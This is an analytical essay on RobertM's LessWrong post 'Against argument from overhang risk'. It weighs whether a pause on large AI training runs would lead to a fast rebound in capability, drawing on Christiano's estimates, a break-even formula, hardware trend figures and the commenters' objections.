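# RobertM's "Against 'argument from overhang risk'" and the dispute over what follows a pause in AI development

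## The argument that a pause would store up faster progress

An AI pause is a halt or cap on some part of AI development. Most proposals target the largest training runs, the computations that produce new models, and would let people keep using existing models. Supporters want the extra time for governments to prepare and for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously oppose a pause, or expect little from it, because chips and research methods would keep improving while it lasted. Once the pause ended, developers would use all these improvements at once, and the world might pass through the dangerous levels of capability faster than if nobody had paused.

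RobertM disputed this in *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, written in August 2023 and published in 2024. RobertM writes on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. The post argues that the rebound would probably be too slow to cancel the time gained. It names no opponents. The argument had already appeared in texts by OpenAI, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others, who did not all mean the same thing by it.

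### What has piled up

An overhang is capability that developers could gain quickly if they chose to and the rules let them, because the inputs to it have piled up unused. Unused chips create a compute overhang, also called a hardware overhang, while better methods not yet applied in the largest training runs create an algorithmic overhang. Usage is looser than this. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a 2023 LessWrong post, reported no consensus on the term. Its writer had asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got several answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The writer thought this definition was useless because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods.

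The oldest usage of "overhang" is about running models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term this way in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) when discussing how fast AI would improve after it reached human level. *Hardware overhang* (2018), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines it as a situation in which the hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody develops the software. The first such system would then soon be followed by many more.

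The LessWrong user devrandom estimated the size of this overhang in April 2024, in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*. Training a model takes far more hardware than running a finished copy. Meta trained its Llama 3 70B model on a cluster of about 24,000 chips. One Nvidia H100 chip can run such a model at roughly 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second. If a working copy needs 40 tokens a second, each chip supports 50 copies and the whole cluster about 1.2 million. If the ratio held for a human-level model, its developer could run about a million copies as soon as training finished. Several commenters doubted that a million identical copies, with the same blind spots, would amount to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task.

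This overhang arises whether or not anybody pauses, because training a model takes more computing power than running it. Supporters of a halt accept this. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on advanced AI, yet *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), says that the end of a training process could free hardware for large numbers of AIs. A pause might enlarge that stock of chips.

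The case against pausing concerns the gap between the largest training run anyone has done and the largest that somebody could do soon. *Taboo “compute overhang”* proposes roughly this as the best candidate for a standard definition of the term. By this measure, the overhang was already wide in the spring of 2023, when the final training run of a leading language model cost around $40 million and the big technology companies, worth about a trillion dollars each, could have spent far more. Heavier spending narrows the gap, but a cap on training runs widens it, because the largest possible run keeps growing while the largest permitted one stays the same.

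Christiano used "overhang" differently in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), to mean cheap improvements that nobody has made because nobody has invested in them. His example was the language-model agent, a language model inside software that lets it pursue a task in many steps. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. He wrote that if they were spending only millions on agents, and agents mattered much to overall performance, a little more money could bring a large jump. He called this "dry tinder". This kind of overhang doesn't depend on a stock of idle chips, but the remedy is again to spend sooner.

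### Why the last stretch may count for more

Opponents of a pause usually think the last years before superintelligence are more useful for making it safe than earlier years, which is partly why a sudden jump worries them. They hope for a slow takeoff, in which AI takes years, rather than days or weeks, to go from roughly human-level to superintelligence. Alignment researchers would then have a long period to work with models advanced enough that much of what they learn would carry over to superintelligence.

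Suppose a three-year pause on training runs shortened a later takeoff from two years to six months. Superintelligence would still arrive eighteen months later than without the pause, but the world would have traded eighteen months with near-superhuman models for thirty-six months with the models it had when the pause began. That is a bad trade if a month with near-superhuman models is worth more than twice a month with the earlier ones. Nearly all of the disagreement about overhangs is over how much a pause would shorten takeoff or how much more the later months are worth.

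OpenAI took up the position in February 2023, in a statement called "Planning for AGI and beyond". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the company's term for AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI preferred a gradual transition to a sudden one, because people and institutions could adjust as it happened, and said its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned the overhang in a single sentence. He wrote that, of the four combinations of short or long timelines to AGI and slow or fast takeoff, many at the company thought short timelines and a slow takeoff the safest, partly because short timelines seemed more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang".

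Altman did not estimate the size of the effect, and the sentence does not mention a pause. OpenAI was recommending that developers move quickly at first and slow down later. In the same statement, Altman expected that leading developers would need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures", and thought it might become important for them to limit how fast the computation used to create new models grows.

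*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) gives the fullest version of the argument. It is a reconstruction by two outsiders, who said that neither of them fully accepted the reasoning. They concede that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be better than a short wait followed by the same takeoff, so the case depends on the claim that waiting makes the takeoff faster. They offer two reasons. The first is that coordination looked easier in 2023 than it might later, because there were a handful of frontier companies, all Western, most of them openly concerned about AI risk, and all dependent on so much computation that nobody could miss what they were doing. The second is that the compute overhang was plausibly smaller than it would become. New chip technology or a surge of capital could enlarge it abruptly, and a moratorium on large training runs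 would add to it directly.

The post therefore concludes that the leading developer might do well to use up the available overhang, even though AGI would then come sooner. The first objection in the comments was that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology and companies can't choose it. One of the writers agreed that nobody can straightforwardly choose a slow takeoff. This is a serious concession because, if AI can improve itself rapidly once it reaches some level, using up spare chips in advance does little to lengthen the late period, and the developer has given up early time for little benefit.

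The post first suggests using time late in AI development to experiment on very powerful systems, where most of the useful safety work might happen, and to have each generation of models help align the next. Regulation also tends to respond to things that already exist, and the public needs practice at living with AI. One commenter guessed that time during takeoff was worth ten times as much to alignment research as time before it.

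Some people in the 2023 debate also argued that a pause would limit the feedback safety researchers get from their experiments. Researchers learn by watching a model misbehave, trying a correction and checking the result. If training runs were capped at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, researchers could test their ideas only on systems that, in their view, people could already align fairly well. They point to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when the field had no general-purpose model to study and produced mostly theory and toy experiments, little of which they think proved useful. The comparison is imperfect, since a cap would have left researchers with GPT-4 to study, far more than they had in 2019. But the argument explains why some people worried about AI see a pause as a loss to safety even before they consider the rebound.

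The argument usually assumes that a realistic pause would leave chip development alone, because graphics chips have so many other uses. Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of computation a dollar buys on these chips doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause on training runs and 256 times as much after twenty years. Lifting the cap in stages would soften the jump, but the hardware developers could lawfully use would still grow faster during those years than it would have without a pause. The increase after a three-year pause would be much smaller, about 2.3 times, before accounting for more chips, larger budgets or better algorithms.

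The idea was still current in 2026. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people now alive should want superintelligence to arrive, given that they will die of other causes without it. His more elaborate model separates the years before AGI exists from a deliberate delay between its completion and its full deployment. Safety improves at a moderate rate before AGI. Once AGI exists, researchers can study the real system and use its help, which produces what he calls a "safety windfall". Progress is very rapid for weeks or months, fast for perhaps a year, close to its earlier pace for several years, and very slow after that. Under these assumptions, the best policy in the model is often to delay deployment for months or a few years once AGI exists. In some scenarios, it also includes hurrying beforehand to reach the windfall sooner.

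Bostrom argues that the windfall is plausible and then builds it into the model, so the results show only what follows if late time is that productive. The model does not include the overhang, which appears instead in a list of fourteen ways a pause could have bad effects. In that scenario, hardware and algorithms progress while AI development is paused, and when the pause ends, explosive advances follow in a world that has had no chance to get used to weaker systems. In a more extreme version, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, at which point nobody can govern it. Bostrom gives neither scenario a probability, and he says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. His summary of the practical upshot, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", includes a pause, provided that it is brief and comes at the end.

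### Christiano's exchange rate

Christiano is the only person in this group who quantified the trade-off. He had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer, and some people in AI safety blamed that work for speeding up the industry. He defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), arguing that holding such techniques back creates an overhang. People would underestimate AI for longer, then realise their mistake and scale up abruptly from a lower level of spending. He expected the great majority of effective safety work to come when researchers had systems much closer to posing a risk, so he thought these effects would "claw back most of the benefits" of the delay. On this account the delay still has some value, and RLHF research was worthwhile overall because it had other benefits.

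Later that year, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano guessed that if better agents sped up AI progress by one day now, progress would slow by about half a day later, because the easy improvements would already be gone when investment rose. He was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day when AI systems are very powerful is about twice as good for technical work on risk as a day now, and in many cases much better.

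If a fraction *c* of a lost day comes back later, and a late day is worth *v* present days, then speeding up by one day changes the total by *cv* − 1 present days. When *c* is 0.5 and *v* is 2, the change is zero, because the world loses a day and gets back half a day that is worth twice as much. With *v* still at 2, Christiano's range for *c*, from 0 to 0.9, gives anything from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 of a day. The estimate is too loose to settle whether acceleration helps or harms, and Christiano called the sign ambiguous.

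His half-day estimate was for the effect of faster work on agents, which he considered a neglected area, and he did not apply it to a pause. He did write that he felt similarly ambivalent about many forms of pause. A commenter on the short-timelines post estimated the same ratio for a pause itself. The commenter guessed that better algorithms matter about as much as Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, so six months gained now would mean three months lost later.

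A footnote to Christiano's post limits how widely the number applies. He points out that the fraction that comes back must average zero across every kind of progress, because speeding everything up by a day brings the end exactly one day closer. The fraction is above zero in fields with little investment, since money can pour into them later. He also puts software and spending specific to machine learning above zero, and improvements in the quantity and quality of chips well below it. By the same reasoning, how much progress comes back after a pause depends on which kinds of progress continue during it. A halt to everything for a year would delay everything by a year and leave no overhang, and restraint on chips in particular would gain more time than it first appears to.

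Christiano argued that each boost to AI training takes longer than the last. If AI companies buy up all the available chips today, they can train bigger models next year. The next boost has to wait until TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes more chips, and the one after that until somebody builds new factories. He even said that if humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012, for $250 million and on worse computers, the risk today would be lower, because further progress would have been slow, expensive and easier to regulate.

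That was a judgment about the past, not advice. In a 2023 comment exchange, Christiano wrote that faster progress had probably gone from net good to net harmful around the time of GPT-3. In the post on sharing information, he again called further acceleration negative in expectation, partly because society had started investing much more in understanding and adapting to the AI it already had. He thought the overhang made acceleration less bad than it looked, but did not make it good.

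He addressed pauses in October 2023 in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a post about commitments by AI developers to stop at stated danger levels unless adequate protections are in place. He thought a global, lasting and properly enforced pause on frontier development, with a moratorium on making some kinds of computing hardware, could significantly reduce the risk, but that the world was unlikely to adopt one without much clearer evidence of danger. He called the effects of a pause by the West alone, on large training runs but not on new hardware, "more ambiguous", because it could lead to faster catch-up growth later, with more hardware, and drive AI development to laxer jurisdictions. The same concern about sudden jumps led him to suggest that governments might limit the growth of the computation used in frontier training, so that society would face more gradual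 change.

### Anthropic's objections are different

The texts of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, do not support adding it to this list, although it builds frontier AI in the name of safety and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued against pausing. "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023) allows for halting AI progress, and "When AI Builds Itself" (June 2026) favours having the option to pause. Amodei raised objections to a pause in 2025 and again in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), but they concern rival states that would carry on, the difficulty of bringing a pause about, and the benefits lost through delay. None of these texts makes the overhang argument. Evidence that capabilities would rebound slowly after a pause would therefore challenge the core of Altman's objections without answering Amodei's.

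## RobertM's case, step by step

RobertM first complains in *Against “argument from overhang risk”* that people who bring up overhangs are often unclear about what they are arguing. He lists four versions of the argument. One is that a pause does more harm than good because of the overhang it creates. A milder one is only that a pause helps less than a simple estimate suggests. The other two are that campaigning for a pause would bring bad publicity, and that the same effort would do more good elsewhere.

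RobertM says little about the campaign. He thought most of the publicity arguments he had seen were either obvious or trivially wrong, and he found it hard to compare a pause with other uses of effort without a concrete model of the trade-offs. Nearly all of the post is about the claim that a pause would do net harm. He never denies the milder claim that some of the time gained would be lost again, so somebody who claims only that can accept most of what he writes. Christiano's guess that half of a lost day comes back later is a version of the milder claim, and it becomes a claim of net harm only if one adds that late days are worth more.

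### The claim he attacks

RobertM splits the net-harm argument into two claims. The first is that most alignment progress will come from studying models close to superhuman. The second is that a pause would make AI advance so much faster afterward that, when it reached a given level of capability, researchers would know less about alignment than they would have without the pause.

RobertM sets aside the claim about near-superhuman models and argues that the claim about the rebound is "not obvious". By the end he goes further and calls such a fast rebound unlikely. He finds several gaps in his opponents' reasoning, which are enough to show that a harmful rebound isn't obvious. To show that it is unlikely, he needs some idea of how long catching up would take, and he gives reasons but no figures for this.

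RobertM starts from the presumption that a pause's first-order effect, buying time, outweighs the rebound, which is a second-order effect because it happens only as a result of the pause. Second-order effects do sometimes outweigh first-order ones, but he thinks people should bet against that until they have looked at the details.

The argument has some merit, because even after a complete rebound, superintelligence arrives no sooner than it would have without a pause. A stockpile of chips alone therefore doesn't show that the pause did harm. An opponent of pausing has to quantify the speed of the rebound and the value of time late in development.

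Neither number follows from the presumption, which itself depends on what one thinks makes AI safer. If calendar time does, delay is the direct effect and the rebound is a complication. But if AI becomes safer through months of access to near-superhuman models, losing those months is the main effect, and the delay matters much less. Most people who make the overhang argument hold the second view, so they have little reason to accept RobertM's starting point.

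### Ten points of capability

The post contains one toy model, in which AI capability starts at 0 and the dangerous level is 10. On the smooth path, AI gains one point in each of ten time steps. On the sudden path, a pause holds it at 0 for nine steps, and it gains all ten points in the last one. RobertM agrees that a sensible person might prefer the smooth path. That path gives researchers five steps with models that score 5 or more, compared with half a step on the sudden path if the points come evenly.

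Both paths reach 10 at the same moment, so the pause in this example does not delay reaching that level. That is close to the worst case for pausing, but RobertM points out that preferring the smooth path still requires three assumptions.

One is that danger begins at 10, not at 9, 7 or 2. If it begins at 2, the smooth path reaches danger after two steps, while the sudden path leaves a little over nine steps to prepare, though with only weak models to study.

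The overhang argument also depends on AI gaining all ten points in the last step. If it gained four and then went back to one point a step, researchers would still get all five steps with models above 5, and AI would reach the dangerous level six steps late.

The remaining assumption is that researchers learn much more from stronger models, or at least that something they learn from safe models carries over to dangerous ones. RobertM says people disagree most about this assumption. He accepts it for the sake of argument and focuses on whether all ten points would arrive at once.

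### Why catching up would take time

In some cases the speed of the rebound hardly matters. If superintelligence was two years away, a three-year pause delays it by at least a year, however fast AI improves afterwards. RobertM adds that this benefit shrinks as superintelligence becomes less likely to have arrived during the pause. The benefit also depends on the pause blocking every route to superintelligence, and a commenter doubted that a cap on training runs would do that.

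His argument for all other cases relies on bottlenecks. He names three inputs to AI progress: hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure. Infrastructure includes the tools for very large training runs and enough very smart people working on the same problem in one place. He expects a pause on large training runs to reduce demand for nearly all of these inputs. Chipmakers would spend less on research and new production, investors would put less money into AI research, and fewer people would enter the field. The stock of unused inputs would still grow, but more slowly than if pre-pause trends had continued.

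RobertM is comparing a pause with what would have happened without one, so he could be right even if chips improved in every year of the pause, as long as they improved more slowly. The size of the effect probably depends on how long the pause lasts. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof expects hardware and algorithms to progress at their usual pace during a six-month pause. Under a five-year cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, felipecalerof expects weaker demand to also slow hardware, because chipmakers improve largely by producing in volume. felipecalerof is not confident about this, since it depends on how strongly hardware makers respond to demand and how much the large cloud companies have already committed to spend. If this is right, RobertM's point about demand applies mostly to pauses of several years and very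 little to the six-month pause that campaigners proposed in 2023.

His other reason is that many steps have to happen in order. Even with money and ideas in hand, developers might need nearly as long to work through an overhang after a pause as they would have needed without the pause. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, describes such a sequence in an example of how Nvidia's H100 chips reach customers, with the delays deliberately exaggerated. One company assembles the chips into modules and tests them, a server maker builds the machines and often helps to install them on another continent, and only then can a cloud company rent them out. This takes eight or nine months from the start of production in the example, but the real chain is generally faster.

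But a delay like this holds up chips that nobody has built yet. If the pause covers only training runs, companies will keep building and installing chips to run existing models. When the pause ends, a developer can switch some of those chips to training. Those chips will have gone through most of the sequence during the pause.

RobertM's point is stronger for algorithms. felipecalerof notes that much algorithmic progress appears only at scale. For example, the methods behind reasoning models would not have worked meaningfully on a model the size of GPT-2, however many experiments researchers ran. Testing new ways of training takes very large runs, which researchers under a cap could not begin until it ended. If each result determines what to try next, extra chips won't shorten the process much.

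RobertM treats the chip shortage of 2023 as "very strong evidence" against a sharp jump after a pause, reasoning that manufacturers who had built too little capacity for a boom would be even more cautious if their largest customers suddenly wanted less. In September 2023, Shilov (2023) reported in *TSMC: Short Supply of HPC GPUs to Persist for 1.5 Years* that TSMC expected the shortage to last another year and a half. Its chairman said the company lacked capacity for an advanced form of packaging, the step that joins a processor and its memory in one unit, and that the chips themselves were not the problem.

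The shortage eased sooner than that. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s H100 AI Chip No Longer Out of Reach* (2024), waiting times for the H100 had fallen from a peak of eight to eleven months to three or four by February 2024, and some customers were reselling their chips. RobertM, a developer and administrator of LessWrong, published the post that May and warned that its mention of a "recent" shortage might be out of date.

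Even in August 2023, the shortage was weaker evidence than he suggests. It shows that chip supply can't jump when demand does, which matters if catching up requires new chips, but an overhang consists of chips that already exist. He also rules out only an extreme jump, in which the overhang removes "all or nearly all bottlenecks" to superintelligence. A rebound could remove far fewer bottlenecks and still cut a two-year late period in half.

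### If only one input slows

RobertM acknowledges that the bottleneck argument requires most inputs to slow together. If a pause slowed a single input, such as hardware production, while everything else continued at the same speed, he would be "much less surprised" by a spike afterwards. He adds that much depends on which input it is.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* gives one reason why the choice of input might matter. In the model, capability is the sum of the logarithms of three quantities: spending on training, computation per dollar, and capability per unit of computation, which the post calls software efficiency. Each has a limit, and the room left below that limit is an overhang. An explosive takeoff begins when total capability crosses a fixed threshold, so less progress on one input before takeoff means more on the others, and whichever input has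 lagged has the most room left to grow. Takeoff is fastest when that input is software, because AI researchers can improve software quickly, while new factories and supercomputers take time to build.

A pause that mainly held back software would therefore leave the largest overhang, and the one used up fastest, for when AI could do the research itself. The post doesn't model that case separately, but says it would resemble one in which developers increase their spending on training three times as fast before takeoff. That change alone raises the maximum speed of takeoff from 25.5 to 28 factors of ten a year. When the model also accounts for a bigger training computer being able to run more copies of the finished AI researcher, the speed rises from 24 to 52. The post calls these numbers illustrative, and some of the settings behind them are arbitrary.

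A cap on large training runs, by contrast, mainly holds down spending, which in this model would slow the takeoff if spending stayed low until takeoff began. The results also count against the advice to use up an overhang by spending heavily now. One reader objected that the model treats the stock of unspent money as fixed, although world spending on AI chips was doubling every couple of years. If so, waiting also enlarges the spending overhang, and spending early looks better than it does in the model.

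### Short late periods and slow ones

RobertM says the researchers who worry about overhangs tend to believe that most alignment progress will happen in a late period lasting a few years at best. They lose the most time to an overhang if catch-up time, the time AI takes after the pause to pass through the levels that the pause held back, is much shorter than that late period. If catching up takes as long or longer, they lose none of it. So someone who expects a late period of about two years must believe AI would catch up within months, "or maybe a year on the outside", to think a pause would do much harm. RobertM thinks the bottlenecks make such a fast catch-up unlikely.

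This is the best argument in the post, because RobertM starts from the opponents' own belief and works out what else they have to believe. Its weakness is that catch-up time and the length of the late period are not independent. If the late period is short because AI systems are by then doing much of the research, they will also be doing it after a pause, and catching up will be quick for the same reason. If a bottleneck makes catching up take at least a year, it also makes the late period last at least a year. The argument therefore depends on how much shorter one is than the other.

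One can also agree with RobertM that AI would not catch up fully and still think a pause harmful. felipecalerof expects progress to "snap back" only part of the way to where it would have been. But if the months of unusually fast progress fall in the window when preparation is most useful, the world has less time in that window and is slightly worse off. This effect shrinks toward zero the further away the window is when the pause ends, because developers will have used up more of the overhang before they reach it. felipecalerof concludes that restrictions should last through the window.

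RobertM admits that he hasn't thought much about worlds in which the end is slow. He guesses at three beliefs that might lead somebody to expect one:

- Extra intelligence brings sharply diminishing returns. He finds this implausible, and says that anybody who believes it has little reason to fear AI in the first place.
- Greater intelligence never produces a sudden change in what a system can do. He thinks that the large differences in achievement among humans contradict this, and says that he doesn't know how to bridge the disagreement.
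- People align each generation of models well enough to control the pace of the next. He thinks this would take far more global coordination than he expects, as well as a good deal of luck with alignment.

He accepts that people who hold either of the last two beliefs might reasonably worry about overhangs. In his summary, he says he asserted "without argument" that a very slow takeoff, or none, is implausible. He does give reasons, but they are too brief to persuade anyone who disagrees.

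The omission matters because the belief in a controlled pace is close to OpenAI's 2023 plan for a slow takeoff. People who expect a long and useful late period have the most to lose from a rebound. If such a plan fails because it needs too much coordination, a pause has a similar problem, since a worldwide halt to large training runs would also need a great deal of coordination.

### When a pause breaks even

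The post contains no calculation, so the formula and numbers that follow are an illustration and not RobertM's own. Suppose a pause on large training runs begins just as a late period of *S* months would have begun. It lasts *D* months, and catching up afterwards takes *E* months. Let a month of the late period be worth *w* months of the pause to alignment research, and let each month of catching up be worth the same as a month of the late period. Without the pause, researchers get *wS*. With it they get *D* + *wE*. The pause gains if

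*D* + *wE* > *wS*, or equivalently *E* > *S* − *D*/*w*.

If the late period would have lasted 24 months, these are the catch-up times, in months, that a pause has to exceed:

| Length of pause | *w* = 1 | *w* = 2 | *w* = 5 | *w* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 | 21 | 22.8 | 23.4 |
| 12 months | 12 | 18 | 21.6 | 22.8 |
| 36 months | none needed | 6 | 16.8 | 20.4 |

After a three-year pause, developers might catch up on 24 months' worth of progress in less time. If late months are worth twice as much as paused ones, as Christiano guessed, the pause is a net gain as long as catching up takes more than six months. If late months are worth ten times as much, catching up has to take more than about 20 months. RobertM treats a year as the longest catch-up time that would do much harm. A year is well above the six-month threshold, so RobertM's case looks comfortable under Christiano's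 guess, but it is far below the 20-month threshold.

So how slow the rebound has to be depends on the value of late time, *w*, which he sets aside at the start. His timing argument avoids depending on *w* only if catching up takes as long as the late period would have, in which case a pause gains whatever *w* is. If catching up takes less time, the argument needs an estimate of *w*, and a good one is hard to find. *Slowing AI*, a short post on the value of time near the end, lists reasons why *w* might be high. Researchers would know better what the critical models will look like, and developers could work on making those particular models safe. But the world might also be changing faster by then, with many more people trying to influence what happens. The post concludes that late time is, roughly, more valuable, but that how much more is unclear even for a single goal.

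The length of the late period matters just as much. If it would have lasted five years rather than two, a three-year pause with *w* at 2 would need a catch-up time of more than 42 months instead of 6. RobertM says little about such slow endings.

A longer pause always scores better in the formula. With *w* at 2 and a two-year late period, any pause of more than four years is a net gain, even if AI catches up overnight. That result is too generous, because the formula values the last month of a pause as much as the first. Researchers who study the same models for years will probably run out of useful things to learn from them. felipecalerof raises this possibility as a reason to let capabilities rise slowly. The formula also leaves out any harm caused by the suddenness of the jump.

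Rearranging the formula again gives the same condition as Christiano's exchange rate, that a pause breaks even when each month of it takes 1/*w* of a month off the late period. If developers could apply all the accumulated progress as soon as the pause ended, a pause during which chips, algorithms and infrastructure improved at half their usual speed would take half a month off the late period for every month it lasted. On that assumption, with *w* at 2, RobertM would need weaker demand to cut the pace of progress by more than half. With *w* at 10, it would have to cut the pace by more than nine-tenths, which is hard to believe while people are still buying chips to run existing models. His conclusion would then depend almost entirely on how long developers need after the pause for steps they can't take during it, such as testing new methods in very large training runs.

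## The replies, and what a pause would have to cover

RobertM asked readers to tell him if he was missing the best arguments about overhangs, and several commenters under *Against "argument from overhang risk"* responded. They mainly objected that he had overestimated how much a cap on large training runs would slow everything else.

### A factor of 32,000

A commenter named Logan asked whether the chip shortage was, contrary to RobertM's reading, evidence that a spike would follow. Logan imagined a three-year pause during which Nvidia releases three more generations of its top graphics card. The RTX 4090 was four times as good at inference as the 3090, so three more improvements of that size would let the same money buy 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much computation.

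Logan expected a realistic pause to cap only the largest training runs, while hobbyists and others kept making models more efficient. Algorithms had historically improved faster than hardware, so Logan added another factor of 64 for them, bringing the total to 4,096. Logan also expected developers to become willing to spend more on a single run as the economic value of AI became obvious. If that budget doubled every year, it would add a factor of 8, for a total of about 32,000. Logan argued that even people who don't think late time is especially valuable should find a jump of that size risky.

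Nvidia doesn't release cards that fast. The 3090 came out in September 2020, the 4090 in October 2022 and the 5090 in January 2025, so three years bring one or perhaps two new generations. At one generation every two years, Logan's fourfold gain per generation compounds to a factor of 8 over three years, not 64. Frontier developers also train on data-centre chips, not gaming cards. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, the chips in the largest training systems went from 0.3 quadrillion operations a second in 2022 to 1 quadrillion in 2024, with 2.5 quadrillion expected in 2026. That is about a fivefold gain per chip every three years.

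Most of the growth in Logan's calculation would also have happened without a pause. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the raw computing power of frontier training systems grows by a factor of about 3.55 a year, counting a system planned for 2026. That rate includes bigger budgets as well as better chips, and it compounds to a factor of about 45 over three years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithmic progress contributes a factor of about 3.5 a year, or 43 over three years. Multiplying the two three-year factors gives growth of about 1,900 times without a pause.

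Logan's total is therefore about seventeen times too high. If a pause held back only the largest training runs and slowed nothing else, developers would have a factor of about 1,900 to catch up on, which would bring them to roughly where they would have been without the pause. Logan's worry about suddenness still applies after the correction, because Logan estimates that even a factor of 64 is more than the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

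### Who buys the chips

RobertM did not dispute the arithmetic, but replied that Logan had ignored the rest of the post, which argues that a pause would reduce demand for nearly every input to AI progress. He asked whether Logan thought Nvidia planned its products without regard to expected demand, and whether the big labs would keep raising their budgets along a smooth exponential throughout the pause. He also asked what would happen if the pause lasted 10 years.

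Logan answered that Nvidia is a video game company as well as a maker of AI chips, and that games had originally paid for the hardware. Logan also argued that demand for inference would keep growing during a pause on large training runs, and thought it "completely implausible" that a handful of labs training the newest models accounted for all the demand. RobertM had claimed only that the labs' demand matters to chipmakers' plans.

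They also disagreed about what had caused the shortage. RobertM attributed it to a manufacturer's caution. Logan suggested two other causes: there are physical limits on how fast anybody can build things, and Nvidia, as a near-monopolist, had reason to sell fewer chips at higher prices. Logan didn't expect the monopoly to last, and so thought the world was in a hardware "underhang", with fewer chips than a competitive market would supply. If so, chip supply might grow quickly during a pause even if demand from the labs fell, because new competitors would be entering the market.

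The point about inference is harder for RobertM to answer than the one about games, because AI companies would keep selling their existing models during a pause.

RussellThor, another commenter, doubted RobertM's claim that fewer people would enter the field during a pause. RussellThor thought this would happen only if the pause lasted five years or more and people around the world expected it to continue. RussellThor also thought spending on hardware research wouldn't fall for a few years, because companies had already made commitments. It might never fall much if people were deploying existing language models everywhere. Robotics, for example, could use a lot of hardware without any further advance in AI.

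### Training runs or chip factories

RussellThor wanted to pause chip factories instead. If a government delays a large factory by five years, the owners can't make up the lost time as programmers can with software. This is close to Christiano's view that restraint on chips gains more time than it first appears to. Pausing factories would also stop the compute overhang from building up, whereas a cap on training runs lets the factories keep making chips.

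The proposal rested partly on RussellThor's forecast, held with more than 90 percent confidence, that the language-model approach was reaching a plateau. RussellThor therefore ranked large training runs as the least of three dangers, behind a greatly improved architecture and greatly improved hardware. As evidence, RussellThor pointed out that Tesla's driving software had needed over 10,000 times as much training data as a person and still fell short of human level. Language models have instead improved rapidly since then. But the case for focusing on chip factories doesn't depend on a plateau, since better hardware also makes large training runs cheaper.

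RussellThor also thought capping training runs could do harm. If the runs turned out to be safe, AI safety advocates would lose credibility. Governments might feel secure while someone developed a different architecture that needed far less training, and researchers would lose the chance to learn about alignment from larger models.

RobertM replied that he was "not here for credibility", and that any loss of credibility would come after the pause had ended. He distrusted arguments that oppose a good measure because it might make people careless, since one can say that about any precaution. He also found RussellThor's position on learning odd. If language models were reaching their limits, he didn't see why larger ones would teach researchers much that existing ones couldn't. RussellThor compared the cap to a fire inspector who recommends a smoke alarm for the toilet but not for the kitchen.

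A related worry is that a cap on training runs would steer research towards systems that are harder to align. RobertM was sceptical when RussellThor raised this, because it implied that the big labs were doing inefficient research and that government intervention would accidentally push them into something better. A commenter made a version of the argument that doesn't require the labs to be inefficient. They argued that language models might be at least as fast a route to AGI as the alternatives, and a safer one, because they take instructions in words and do much of their thinking in words that people can read. If a pause sent researchers to other approaches, the first AGI might lack both properties.

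The same commenter saw a reason to expect the opposite. Developers who could not train larger models might work more on building agents out of existing ones, which the commenter considered the best chance for alignment. Larger models might also lose the close connection between their reasoning and the text they produce, and a pause would postpone that.

Restricting computing power could also encourage research into efficiency. Developers whose chip supplies are growing rapidly have little reason to look for efficiencies that are hard to find, and a cap would give them a reason. If some of the resulting methods also worked at large scale, developers would have both them and the extra chips once the cap was lifted, which would add to the algorithmic overhang. RobertM expects a pause to have the opposite effect on research.

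### The scope of the pause

One commenter said the disagreement was mainly about what kind of pause people had in mind. The commenter thought RobertM's reasoning worked for a pause that thoroughly stopped AI research, because then only the hardware would improve much, but considered such a pause unrealistic. If governments only capped the largest training runs and all other research continued, the commenter wrote, "we get 90% of the problem with overhang". Algorithms and hardware would improve almost as fast as before, since language models were already worth money. Investors might even gain a reason to fund new AI companies, which could use the pause to catch up with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and then race them when it ended.

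The 90 percent figure is a guess, but it would be decisive if correct. Suppose it means that chips and methods accumulate at nine-tenths of their usual pace during a cap, and that developers can apply all of them as soon as it ends. A one-year cap before a two-year late period would then add twelve months before that period and shorten it by almost eleven. The cap would help alignment research only if a late month were worth less than about 1.1 present months, and Christiano guessed that it was worth two. RobertM could no longer argue that little would accumulate during the cap, though he could still reply that developers would need time to apply what had accumulated.

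The two sides talked past each other in much of the thread because they expected different effects from the same pause. RobertM describes a pause on large training runs but expects it to slow nearly every input to AI development. His critics expect it to stop the largest runs and let most other work continue. The two sides could agree on how a rebound works and still disagree about whether this pause would cause a large one.

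In a later LessWrong thread, the user yams asked people to stop appealing to compute overhang. Yams wrote that the argument had become nearly indefensible because AI progress had "wildly accelerated chip manufacture". RobertM agreed. He thought events since his post had supported its argument, and cited attempts to build and restart nuclear power plants to supply nearby data centres.

Those power plants are good evidence against the idea that hardware would have grown at the same pace without AI. They are weaker evidence that a cap on training runs would slow construction, because data centres also need electricity for inference. The size of the slowdown would depend on how much of the demand comes from the training that the cap would forbid.

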